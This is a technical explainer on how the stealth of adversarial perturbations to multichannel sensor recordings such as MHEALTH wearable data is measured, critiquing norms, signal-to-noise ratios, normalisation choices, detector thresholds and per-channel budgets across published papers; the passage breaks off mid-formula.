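# Measuring the Stealth of Adversarial Examples in Multichannel Sensor Data

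## Sensor recordings, adversarial examples and what "stealthy" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Photographs are the best-known case, but the idea applies equally to sensor recordings, such as motion data from a fitness band, pressure readings from a hydraulic pump, or the trace from a heart monitor. Researchers who build such alterations tend to call them stealthy, imperceptible or concealed, and usually give a number in support. That number may measure the overall size of the alteration, its spread over the sensors, whether a human viewer would notice it, or whether it would set off an automatic alarm. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

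### The recording as a table

A body-worn activity recogniser is a convenient example. The data come from UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MHEALTH* (2014), a public set of recordings of ten volunteers doing twelve activities, from lying down to running, with sensors strapped to the chest, right wrist and left ankle. The recordings contain 23 streams of numbers, called channels, each sampled 50 times a second.

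| Sensor | What it measures | Worn on | Channels | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | acceleration along three axes | chest, ankle, wrist | 9 | m/s² |
| Gyroscope | rate of turn about three axes | ankle, wrist | 6 | degrees per second |
| Magnetometer | magnetic field along three axes | ankle, wrist | 6 | "local" |
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | the heart's electrical signal, two leads | chest | 2 | mV |

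(The magnetometer's unit really is just "local" in the documentation.)

A recogniser processes a recording one window at a time. A window $X$ is a table of $T$ time steps by $D$ channels, where $x_{t,d}$ is the reading of channel $d$ at time step $t$. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, attacks a recogniser trained on these data. It uses ten-second windows with $T = 500$ and $D = 23$, so the model receives 11,500 numbers and returns one activity. A new window starts every second, so most readings appear in ten different windows.

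### Perturbations, attackers and success rates

The perturbation is the difference $\delta = X' - X$ between the altered window $X'$ and the original $X$. It is a table of the same shape, and it is mostly zeros if the attacker controls only one sensor. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) gives the standard definition, in which $X'$ is an adversarial example if the model's output for it differs from its output for $X$ and the size of $\delta$ stays within a limit $\epsilon$. The size is measured by a norm, a rule that reduces the whole table to one number.

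*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) notes that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than inputs with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation, so the perturbation's size does not explain its effect.

The field shares most of its vocabulary for attackers, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sets out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker has almost no knowledge of it and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls somewhere in between. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

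A claim of stealth also needs to specify whether the attacker knows the alarm system. NIST's concept of "white-box" covers knowledge of the defences, but usage is looser, and two papers that use the term give the attacker different levels of access. The MHEALTH preprint gives its attacker full access to the recogniser and argues for stealth from the size and frequency of the perturbations, without testing them against a detector. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker access to both the prediction model and the detector.

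The attack success rate is the share of attacked windows on which the model gives the wrong output the attacker wanted. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) counts any prediction that differs from the true class as a success. With twelve activities, any of eleven classes would then count, whereas a targeted attack must produce one specific class. The MHEALTH preprint's headline figure of 96.46% is for targeted attacks, averaged over 96 sensor and target-activity pairs.

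An attack's success rate also depends on which windows are in the denominator. The preprint sensibly counts only windows that the model classified correctly before the attack and that didn't already belong to the target activity. Its recogniser classified 1,134 of 1,202 test windows correctly, so if an untargeted count included all 1,202, an attack that changed nothing would score 5.7%.

### Normalisation

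Models rarely receive raw readings, because engineers put the channels on a common scale before training, usually with z-score or min-max normalisation. Z-score normalisation subtracts a channel's average and divides by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. Min-max normalisation subtracts the channel's minimum and divides by its range, so every training value lands between 0 and 1.

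For an accelerometer channel with a standard deviation of 2 m/s² and a range from −20 to 20 m/s², a change of 1 m/s² becomes 0.5 after z-scoring and 0.025 after min-max scaling. A limit of 0.1 therefore permits a change of 0.2 m/s² under z-scoring and 4 m/s² under min-max scaling. Min-max scaling is also sensitive to outliers. A single hard knock in the training data that doubles the range will halve the reported size of every perturbation, while barely changing the standard deviation. The reported size of a perturbation therefore means little unless the reader knows the scale used.

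The preprint on MHEALTH describes min-max scaling for each channel and a limit of 0.6, which would let an attacker move any reading by 60% of its channel's range. Yet it calls the perturbation stealthy because the reported average is only 1.7% of the data range. The 1.7% comes from dividing 23.1, the square root of the summed squares of the perturbation over the whole window, by 1,359.75, the span of the data. This wrongly compares a total over many readings with the span of a single reading. The span would also be 1 after min-max scaling, so the 1,359.75 must be in raw units.

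Over the 1,500 entries of a three-axis sensor, the 23.1 works out at about 0.6 per reading, which is the entire budget. If the data was scaled as described, the typical reading moved by more than half its channel's range, which is too much to call stealthy. If the attack ran on raw data, the typical reading moved by something like 0.6 m/s² or 0.6 degrees per second, a far smaller change. Raw data seems more likely, since a scaled reading that starts near the middle of its range can't move by 0.6 without leaving the scale. But that is a guess, and the stealth claim depends on whether it is right.

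### Detectors, thresholds and two kinds of error

An anomaly detector assigns each recording a score, higher for stranger recordings, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A false alarm is an alarm on an unaltered window, and a miss is an altered window that triggers no alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

Chebolu and colleagues, working with a 17-channel hydraulic test rig, set their detection threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on held-back data. This should give a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but the rate on the test data was 3.18%. At that threshold, one version of their detector flagged 82.8% of random single-channel corruptions. With the same false-alarm rate, a wearable that checked every ten seconds would test 8,640 separate windows a day and produce about 275 false alarms. Few wearers would put up with that, and raising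 the threshold to reduce false alarms would let more alterations through.

A false-positive rate also depends on whether it counts time points or windows. *VUS* (2025), a paper on accuracy measures for anomaly detection, counts time points and divides the number of normal points wrongly flagged by the number of all normal points. If each of the 500 time steps in a window had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, more than 99% of clean windows would contain at least one. Real false flags tend to come in clumps, so the true figure would be lower.

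Detectors also differ in their training data. Some are trained only on normal recordings and flag whatever departs from them. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, built such a detector from unaltered recordings and used it to detect four kinds of attack on 85 datasets. Other detectors are trained on examples of attacks. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, trained a classifier to separate original recordings from ones they had attacked, starting with strong attacks and weakening them each round.

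*DODEM* (2023), which deals with industrial sensors, calls training on clean data more realistic because a defender may have no attacked samples to learn from. A detector trained this way can also give different results from a classifier trained on attacks. The classifier may miss an attack that was not in its training data, even if that attack gets a very high anomaly score from a model of normal data. It may also detect an attack it was trained on that the model of normal data misses because the alteration mimics ordinary variation.

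The names for these approaches are inconsistent. *PaAno* (2026) calls training on normal data alone "semi-supervised", *Do Deep Neural Networks Contribute to Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2022) calls it "unsupervised", and NIST uses "semi-supervised" for training where a few examples are labeled. Checking what was in the training set is safer than relying on the name.

### Why "imperceptible" does not carry over from images

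The word comes from computer vision, where its meaning is fairly clear. NIST describes a perturbation so small that a person still recognises the picture correctly while the classifier errs. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), an early study, applied the word to noise added to a recording from an ECG dataset. Using it for sensor recordings causes several problems.

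Pixels share one scale and have broadly similar noise. The 23 channels of the activity recogniser use four different units, and their noise depends on what the wearer is doing. An extra 0.5 m/s² at the ankle is hard to see in a runner's readings but easy to see in those of someone lying down.

The channels also depend on one another. The ankle's accelerometer and gyroscope both respond to the same step, so even a small change to one without a matching change to the other can break a relation that holds throughout normal recordings. Neighbouring pixels in an image are related too, but they don't come from physically separate instruments whose readings should agree.

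People can look at a photograph directly, but they can see a window of sensor data only after someone plots it and chooses the channels and vertical scale. People are rather good at spotting changes in a plotted line. Gu and colleagues compare altering one point in a time series to altering a whole row or column of pixels, and Sokerin and colleagues likewise argue that numerically small changes are easy to see in a plotted series. But in many deployments the readings go straight from sensor to model and nobody plots them, so calling a change "imperceptible" is trivially true and uninformative.

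A person looking at an altered photograph of a cat can also confirm that it still shows a cat. Few people could do this for 500 rows of gyroscope readings, and limiting the size of the change is a poor substitute. In Belkhouja and Doppa's experiments, adversarial examples made under the usual limits could lie farther from the original recording than recordings of two different classes lay from each other. When that happens, the model's new answer isn't clearly wrong. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) also rejects the usual norms as a measure of whether two time series are indistinguishable, and proposes a different distance.

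### Four questions

Calling an alteration stealthy may be a claim about its size, its location, who could see it, or what would flag it. Norms and decibel ratios measure size. Describing location requires the share of the change that falls on each channel. A claim about who could see the change should specify a viewer and a display, but often specifies neither. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which studies a model that reads beam-loss signals in a particle accelerator, reports that an attack left the rest of the trace "visually and semantically unchanged", based on the authors' own inspection of one example. A claim about what would flag the change should name a detector and a threshold.

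Any two of these answers can conflict. Size and place are the simplest example. Adding 0.01 to all 11,500 entries of a window gives a sum of squares of 1.15. Reaching the same sum of squares on a single channel means adding about 0.048 to each of its 500 readings, nearly five times as much per reading, while the other 22 channels stay unchanged.

The size of a perturbation also doesn't determine how visible it is. Adding 0.05 to every reading in a channel gives the same sum of squares as alternately adding and subtracting 0.05, but the first shifts the whole plotted line while the second only makes it fuzzier. Gu and colleagues argue that people notice the shift more easily, yet they report their own gain in imperceptibility as a 17.4% reduction in perturbation size.

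Attacks held to the same size limits can differ in how often they set off an alarm. Chebolu and colleagues compared attacks on the same channels, with the same limits on the gain and offset of each compromised channel. Attacks in a random direction set off the alarm in a median of 95.9% of cases, compared with 36.5% for attacks in the direction to which the detector responds least.

Whether someone notices a change depends on which channels they are watching, as well as on which channels it affects. If the whole change falls on the ankle magnetometer, someone watching all 23 channels might spot it, but someone watching only the heart trace can't.

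The size of a change and its split across channels are not enough to tell whether a detector will flag it. For example, a detector might score the gap between two ankle channels that normally rise and fall together. Adding 1 to both channels leaves the gap unchanged, but adding 1 to one and subtracting 1 from the other shifts it by 2, even though both changes have the same size and are split evenly between the channels.

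People and detectors can each miss changes that the other catches. Suppose a channel is scaled from 0 to 1 and plotted 400 pixels tall, and its consecutive readings normally differ by about 0.0005. A jitter of 0.001 up and down on alternate readings moves the line by less than half a pixel, which is too little to see, but consecutive readings now differ by about 0.002, so a detector that scores those differences flags it. A steady drift that climbs by 0.1 over the window visibly moves the line, by 40 pixels, but adds only 0.0002 per step, so the same detector misses it.

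## Perturbation energy and the norms that measure it

Most published stealth figures describe the size of the perturbation $\delta$. Four norms cover nearly all of the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of entries where } \delta_{t,d} \neq 0 \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_{t,d} |\delta_{t,d}|$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{t,d} \delta_{t,d}^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_{t,d} |\delta_{t,d}|$$

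L0 counts the altered readings. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count unchanged, but it is usually called one. L1 sums the absolute changes in the readings, and L-infinity is the largest of those changes. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed windows, treated as points in $TD$-dimensional space.

Some papers count altered time steps instead of altered entries. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, knew of no other measure designed specifically for adversarial time series, and considered this count insufficient. With 23 channels, one altered time step can contain from 1 to 23 altered entries, so the two counts are not interchangeable.

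### Energy, root mean square and decibels

The perturbation energy $E$ is the square of the L2 norm. Dividing it by the number of entries gives the mean squared error (MSE), and the square root of that is the root mean square (RMS), which is back in the units of the readings:

$$E = \|\delta\|_2^2 \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{E}{TD} \qquad \text{RMS} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{TD}}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the energy of the recording with the energy of the perturbation, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

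$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum x_{t,d}^2}{\sum \delta_{t,d}^2} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\text{RMS}(X)}{\text{RMS}(\delta)}$$

At 0 dB the perturbation is as strong as the recording, and each halving of the perturbation adds about 6 dB.

The activity recogniser's window has 500 by 23 entries, z-scored to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. If every entry moves up or down by 0.1 standard deviations, the perturbation's energy is 11,500 × 0.01 = 115, its L2 norm is √115 ≈ 10.7, and the SNR is 10 log₁₀(11,500/115) = 20 dB. Changing only one reading, by about 10.7 standard deviations, gives the same energy.

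| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | RMS | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every entry | 11,500 | 1,150 | 10.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 dB |
| 0.48 on all of one channel | 500 | 240 | 10.7 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 20 dB |
| one spike of 10.7 | 1 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0.1 | 20 dB |

L2, RMS and SNR are the same in every row, since all of them depend only on the energy. The L-infinity norm differs by a factor of 107, the largest gap possible for a window of this size, because

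$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{TD}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

An L-infinity limit therefore also caps the L2 norm, though loosely. An L2 limit of 10.7 does little to restrain any single reading.

*CatBack* (2025), a paper on attacks against models of tabular data, lists norms as the usual measure of perturbation size for images and SNR for voice, and finds no accepted measure for table entries. Sensor research uses both norms and SNR. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for testing seizure detectors on brain-wave recordings, adds random noise at six SNR values from 0 to 100 (presumably decibels, since a plain ratio of 0 would leave no signal). The detector found 36% of seizures in the heaviest noise and 57% in the lightest. Testing at several SNR values is more informative than testing at one, but this test covers only random noise.

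The signal term of the ratio also varies from window to window, because z-scoring fixes the variance only over the training data as a whole. A perturbation with an RMS of 0.1 gives 9.5 dB in a window whose own RMS is 0.3, and 26 dB in a window whose RMS is 2. The same perturbation can therefore appear 16 dB stealthier when the wearer starts running.

*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) uses a perturbation-to-signal ratio, which is the inverse of the SNR. It also computes an amplitude ratio for each time step by dividing the size of each change by the size of the reading it alters, then averaging over the channels. An average of ratios can be very different from a ratio of totals. If two readings are 1 and 0.01, and each changes by 0.01, the individual ratios are 1% and 100%, which average about 50%, but the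 L2 norm of the change is 1.4% of the L2 norm of the readings.

Readers can also confuse power with amplitude. At an SNR of 20 dB, the perturbation has 1% of the recording's power and 10% of its amplitude, and a paper could report either percentage.

### Why an L2 figure needs T and D

The L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of entries when each entry changes by the same amount, so readers can't compare L2 figures across papers without knowing $T$ and $D$. An L2 norm of 10.7 means a typical change of 0.1 per entry over 11,500 entries, but 1.07 over a single-channel series of 100 readings.

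The L2 norm of a perturbation can grow with the number of features even when the typical change per feature stays the same. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) ran the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attack on several datasets, limiting the change to any one feature to 0.3. Against a logistic regression model, the average L2 norm was 0.78 on a diabetes dataset with 8 features and 1.53 on a breast cancer dataset with 30. The second norm is about twice the first, but dividing them by √8 and √30 gives 0.277 and 0.279, so the typical change per feature was nearly identical.

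RMS removes the dependence on window size, provided that everyone averages over the same entries. In the table above, the change of 0.48 on one channel has an RMS of 0.1 over the window and 0.48 over the affected channel. Adding ten channels that the attacker doesn't alter would lower the window RMS to 0.083, although the perturbation would be the same. Papers that report an RMS for an attack on one sensor need to specify whether the average covers that sensor or the whole window.

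An L-infinity figure may be a limit the experimenter set rather than a result. A bounded attack searches for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed limit, while an unbounded attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works. In tests by He and colleagues, FGSM had an average L-infinity norm of 0.3000 in almost every combination of dataset and model because they had set the limit at 0.3. For the unbounded attacks they tested, the size of the perturbation depends on the model and the attack, so comparing the two kinds on L-infinity partly compares an experimenter's choice with a measurement.

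The choice of norm can also reverse which of two attacks counts as stealthier. On the diabetes data, again against logistic regression, He and colleagues found that LowProFool, an unbounded attack designed for tabular data, had a higher average L-infinity norm than FGSM (0.52 against 0.30) but a slightly lower L2 norm (0.75 against 0.78). LowProFool changed some features more than FGSM did and others less.

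### Dividing by the data

A relative measure divides the perturbation by some property of the data, so that 0.5 °C and 0.5 m/s² become comparable. The most common is the perturbation ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|X\|}$$

The relative perturbation size is the norm of the perturbation divided by the norm of the recording, on the reasoning that large readings can hide large changes. With L2 norms, this ratio is another form of the SNR, and an SNR of 20 dB corresponds to a ratio of 10%.

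Wang and colleagues object that time series often have large values but vary within a narrow range. They replace the denominator with that range and call the result the domain perturbation ratio:

$$\rho^* = \frac{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|}{\sum_t \|R_t\|}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the row of changes at time step $t$, and $R_t$ holds each channel's range (highest minus lowest value) at that step across all recordings in the dataset. The paper's results fit only a step-by-step sum, although it prints the numerator as $\|\delta\|$, which looks like a norm of the whole window. On a two-channel dataset, it reports FGSM ratios of 24.5% under L1, 25.9% under L2 and 29.0% under L-infinity. Whole-window norms of such a widespread perturbation would differ much more.

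The third option comes from tables, where He and colleagues argue that a given change stands out more in a feature with a narrow distribution. Their sensitivity metric divides each change by the standard deviation $s_i$ of its feature:

$$\text{SEN} = \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{s_i}$$

This is the L1 norm after dividing each feature's change by its standard deviation, and as a sum it grows with the number of features. The published values look more like averages, such as 1.99 for FGSM on the 30-feature dataset. If the features run from 0 to 1, as a common limit of 0.3 suggests, no standard deviation can exceed 0.5, and the reported L2 norm then implies a sum of more than 15. Anyone applying the metric to 11,500 entries needs to know whether it is a sum or an average before comparing results.

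A skin-temperature channel shows how much the denominator matters. Suppose its readings centre on 33 °C, range from 32 to 34 °C, and have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. An attacker raises every reading by 0.5 °C.

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation ratio | readings of about 33 °C | 1.5% |
| SNR, raw readings | readings of about 33 °C | 36 dB |
| Domain perturbation ratio | range of 2 °C | 25% |
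| Sensitivity, per reading | standard deviation of 0.4 °C | 1.25 |
| SNR, after subtracting the mean | standard deviation of 0.4 °C | −1.9 dB |

The change is negligible according to the perturbation ratio but stronger than the signal according to the last row. The perturbation ratio is misleading here because, unlike the range and the standard deviation, it depends on where the scale puts its zero. Converting the same readings to kelvin would cut it from 1.5% to about 0.16% without changing the recording or the attack. The ratio has the same problem on any channel with a large constant part, such as an accelerometer axis that includes gravity.

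In Wang and colleagues' tests, dividing by the range showed that the same L-infinity limit was small for one dataset and large for another. They ran FGSM with its default setting of 0.3 on ten single-channel datasets, and its domain perturbation ratio was 8.2% on one and 71.5% on another. If the attack moved every reading by the full 0.3, the average ranges in those two datasets were about 3.6 and 0.42.

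Averages over datasets can hide how much the ratio varies. For an attack called JSMA, the paper reports an average ratio of 15.1%, using a "modified mean" that drops the highest and lowest of the ten results. The highest was 215.5%, more than twice the data's range, and the plain average is 33.7%. The paper labels an attack "Excellent" when the ratio is below 10% and a second measure, the camouflage coefficient, is below 0.8. The coefficient compares an altered recording with typical members of each class. The paper does not derive the 10% threshold from a viewing test or a detector.

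The range and the standard deviation are usually computed over the whole dataset. In the activity data, this includes both runners and people lying down, so a change that is small relative to either measure can still be far larger than normal movement at rest.

### Root mean square as evidence of stealth

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) used RMS as their main measure of stealth in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*. A backdoor attack plants a pattern, called a trigger, in some of a model's training data, so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. The paper's triggers differed between recordings, each capped at 10% of the recording's amplitude (its maximum minus its minimum).

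The RMS of the triggers, scaled by each recording's magnitude, ranged from 0.008 to 0.021 on seven single-channel datasets. Over all 13 datasets, the average was 2.1% of the amplitude. If that is a plain average, the other six datasets must have averaged about 2.9%, roughly double the 1.4% average of the first seven. Five of those six are multichannel, so the 2.1% figure probably understates the relative size of the triggers on multichannel data.

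The paper also reports the RMS for the top 1% of values, which ranged from 0.039 to 0.072 across the seven datasets. On earthquake data it was 0.061, nearly eight times the RMS for the full recording. Jiang and colleagues conclude from this gap that only a small part of each recording changes much. Their reading is fair, and the gap also shows how much an overall RMS can understate the largest changes.

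The paper compares the triggers with a fixed power-line hum set at 10% of the amplitude and describes their 2.1% as much lower, but the two percentages may measure different things. If the hum is roughly sinusoidal and 10% is its height above the centre line, its RMS is about 7%. If 10% is the full height from trough to peak, the RMS is about 3.5%. In either case the triggers would still be smaller on average, though by less than the paper suggests.

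The RMS figures also don't show how the trigger was divided among the channels in the multichannel datasets, or how it compared with the ordinary noise in each recording. A change of 2% of the amplitude is easy to miss in a noisy signal but stands out in a very clean one. Jiang and colleagues use plots to argue that their triggers look natural, pointing out that the hum leaves a suspicious sawtooth over the whole signal while their own triggers are smooth, a property that has no effect on RMS.

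### What energy leaves out, and why norms remain useful

Shuffle the 11,500 entries of a perturbation into any order, flip any of their signs, and the four norms, the energy and the RMS all stay exactly the same. No figure for energy can therefore support a claim about where a change falls, what shape it has over time or whether related channels still agree. Dividing by standard deviations makes it matter which channel a change falls on, but the order in time still makes no difference, and neither do the correlations between channels. (Whitened distance, a measure used in anomaly detection, takes account of the correlations.)

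Energy supports claims about size if the scaling and the window stay fixed. If two attacks alter the same windows under the same normalisation, the one with half the RMS made smaller changes in the root-mean-square sense. A size limit can also have a physical basis. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* sets its L-infinity limits from the standard deviation of the electronic noise in each channel, so an alteration within the limit is no larger than errors the instrument could plausibly produce without an attack.

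That paper also notes that its model normalises and pads the signal before classifying it, which restricts the possible inputs in ways that an L-infinity limit does not capture. If a model rescales each window by that window's own minimum and maximum, for instance, altering one extreme reading changes every number that reaches the classifier. A perturbation can therefore have an L0 of 1 in the raw signal and 500 after normalisation.

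One argument for keeping norms is that anyone can compute an L2 norm from two recordings, without recruiting viewers or training a detector, and convert it if the paper gives $T$, $D$ and the scaling. Squared L2 is also differentiable, with gradient $2\delta$, so researchers can include it directly in an optimisation problem. L0 is much harder to optimise because it changes only in jumps. Benchmarks do not report norms consistently, however. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) lists the measures used in earlier benchmarks of adversarial attacks. Several image benchmarks report L2 or L-infinity, while the entry for time series gives only an attack success rate.

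The stronger argument is that norms allow guarantees. Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input and combines the model's answers. As *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) sets out, the combined answer of a two-class model can't change for any perturbation whose L2 norm is below

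$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $p$, which must exceed one half, is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the original answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) applies the approach to time-series classifiers.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius $r$ is 1.16. On the 500-by-23 window, this covers an even change of about 0.011 standard deviations per reading, or a single spike of 1.16. These perturbations are small, but the guarantee holds however they are arranged over time and channels. L2 is a poor measure of stealth because it doesn't depend on that arrangement, but this same property is useful here because a defender doesn't know which arrangement an attacker will choose.

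Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fortifying Time Series* that such guarantees cover the wrong set of perturbations. They show that a small distortion in time can raise the norm distance between two series from 0.2 to 1.4 without changing their meaning. Similarly, delaying a one-reading spike of height 1 by one time step gives an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41, even if the delay is harmless. They prefer dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that lets parts of a series shift or stretch before comparing them. In their experiments with DTW-based attacks, anomaly detectors with a DTW guarantee scored up to 18.7% better than detectors with a norm guarantee on F1, a measure that combines missed anomalies and false alarms.

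The DTW guarantee is itself a conversion of an L2 guarantee. Liu and colleagues start from an L2 radius $r$ and obtain a DTW radius

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M \quad \text{if } r > R, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$R$ is the L2 norm, over the whole window, of the distances the recording strays from each reading within the permitted time shift. $M$ is the largest contribution from any single time step. A recording that changes a lot within the permitted shift has a large $R$ and may get no guarantee. With $r = 1.16$ on the 500-by-23 window, the guarantee is lost once the readings typically stray by about 0.011 standard deviations, which a body-worn accelerometer probably exceeds in almost any activity. Shorter windows or heavier smoothing noise would help, but on large multichannel windows the L2 guarantee may be the only one available.

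## How the change is divided among sensors

An L2 limit of 10.7 lets an attacker change one ankle channel a lot or all 23 channels a little. These changes look very different to anyone who checks the channels separately.

### Three kinds of limit

A global budget is a single limit on the whole perturbation, such as $\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$. Per-channel budgets replace that one number with a list of limits:

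$$\|\delta_{\cdot,d}\|_2 \le \epsilon_d \quad \text{for } d = 1, \dots, D$$

The column $\delta_{\cdot,d}$ contains the changes to channel $d$. A sensor-count limit allows the attacker to alter at most $k$ sensors, each by any amount.

Suppose the change to each channel has a norm of at most 2.24, which is the norm of a change of 0.1 standard deviations to all 500 of its readings. An attacker can still reach a total norm of 10.7, but only by changing all 23 channels up to the limit. An attacker who controls a single channel can reach only 2.24, or 1/23 of the energy. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 has much the same effect, because the change to a channel can't have a norm above 2.24 if each reading moves by at most 0.1. Attacks with an L-infinity limit therefore already have per-channel limits, all equal on whatever scale the experimenter chose.

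A mixed norm measures the change within each channel and then combines the results across channels:

$$\|\delta\|_{2,q} = \Big(\sum_{d} \|\delta_{\cdot,d}\|_2^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}$$

With $q = 2$ this is the ordinary L2 norm. With $q = 1$ it adds up the channel norms, and as $q$ goes to infinity it becomes the largest of them. By the same convention as L0, $q = 0$ stands for the number of altered channels. Here are three perturbations of the z-scored activity window, all with the same energy:

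| Perturbation | L2 | Sum of channel norms | Largest channel norm | Channels altered | SNR, whole window | SNR, worst channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on all 23 channels | 10.7 | 51.4 | 2.24 | 23 | 20 dB | 20 dB |
| 0.28 on one three-axis sensor | 10.7 | 18.6 | 6.19 | 3 | 20 dB | 11.2 dB |
| 0.48 on one channel | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 1 | 20 dB | 6.4 dB |

The even change is the stealthiest of the three when measured by the largest channel norm, but the least stealthy when measured by the sum of channel norms or the number of changed channels. Neither ranking is right in general, because some alarms check each channel separately and others count the channels that look odd.

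The last column follows from the allocation share $a_d$, the fraction of the perturbation energy that falls on channel $d$. If all channels have the same variance, then

$$\text{SNR}_d = \text{SNR} - 10 \log_{10}(D\,a_d)$$

When the perturbation is split evenly, $a_d = 1/D$ and the correction is zero. Putting it all on one of 23 channels makes that channel's signal-to-perturbation ratio 13.6 dB lower than the overall ratio. If the overall ratio is 20 dB, the channel's ratio is 6.4 dB, and the perturbation has 23% of the channel's power and 48% of its amplitude, which few people would call small. The gap between the two ratios grows with the number of channels. With 100 channels, a perturbation at 20 dB overall could be as strong as the signal on the one channel it changes.

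### Counting sensors

Limiting the number of sensors makes sense if the attacker has broken into one device and not the others. L0 counts altered readings, not altered sensors, so it is the wrong measure for this limit. Altering every reading of one accelerometer gives an L0 of 1,500, while altering a single reading on each of the eight sensors gives an L0 of 8.

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed. Applied to wearables, this rule would count a sensor as changed if any of its channels has changed at any time step.

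Shen, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models*, prefer L0 to L2 as a measure of imperceptibility. They assume that people are less likely to notice a sparser perturbation, and add that multichannel data give a detector more correlations to analyse. On four kinds of data, including activity recordings, their best attack cut the average L0 distance by 64% compared with ZOO, an older attack. Of the six attacks compared, ZOO had the lowest L2 distance but the second-highest L0 distance, so which attack looks stealthier depends largely on the measure. Shen and colleagues didn't test their assumption about sparsity on viewers or on a detector. Their point about correlations also concerns how many channels change, which L0 doesn't record.

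Changing fewer pixels may not make an attack harder to notice. Croce and Hein show a photograph in which an attack altered only 0.04% of the pixels, yet the altered dots are plainly visible. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) points out that an ordinary L0 attack does not limit how much each pixel changes, so the altered pixels can look nothing like their surroundings. Later methods therefore also limit the size of each change.

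A limit on the number of sensors an attacker can alter doesn't limit how much each one changes. An attacker restricted to one sensor could replace all its readings and still comply. The limit therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the size of the change to each sensor, and research on combined limits continues. For example, *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on allocating perturbations under joint global and local constraints.

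### Scaling the budget to the channel

If each channel has its own limit, someone has to choose 23 numbers. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, write the general form as

$$\|\Omega\,\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix of weights. If only the diagonal is non-zero, a feature that changes alone may change by $\epsilon/\Omega_{dd}$, so doubling its weight halves its allowance. (Off-diagonal weights bring in the correlations between features, as whitened distance does.)

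The obvious scales for a sensor are the instrument's noise, its range and the ordinary variation of its readings, and limits based on them can differ widely. The MHEALTH accelerometers measure up to 6 g in either direction, a span of about 118 m/s². Suppose one channel has a standard deviation of 2 m/s² over the dataset and a noise standard deviation of 0.02 m/s² when the sensor lies on a table. Then 1% of the range is 1.2 m/s², 10% of the dataset standard deviation is 0.2 m/s², and one noise standard deviation is 0.02 m/s². An author could call any of these limits small, although the largest is 60 times the smallest. Noise-based limits, like those in the collimator study, are the strictest of the three and the only ones with a clear physical meaning.

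A fourth option is to let the limit vary from moment to moment. Croce and Hein do this for images. For a greyscale picture, they allow pixel $i$ to change by at most

$$|\delta_i| \le \kappa\,\sigma_i$$

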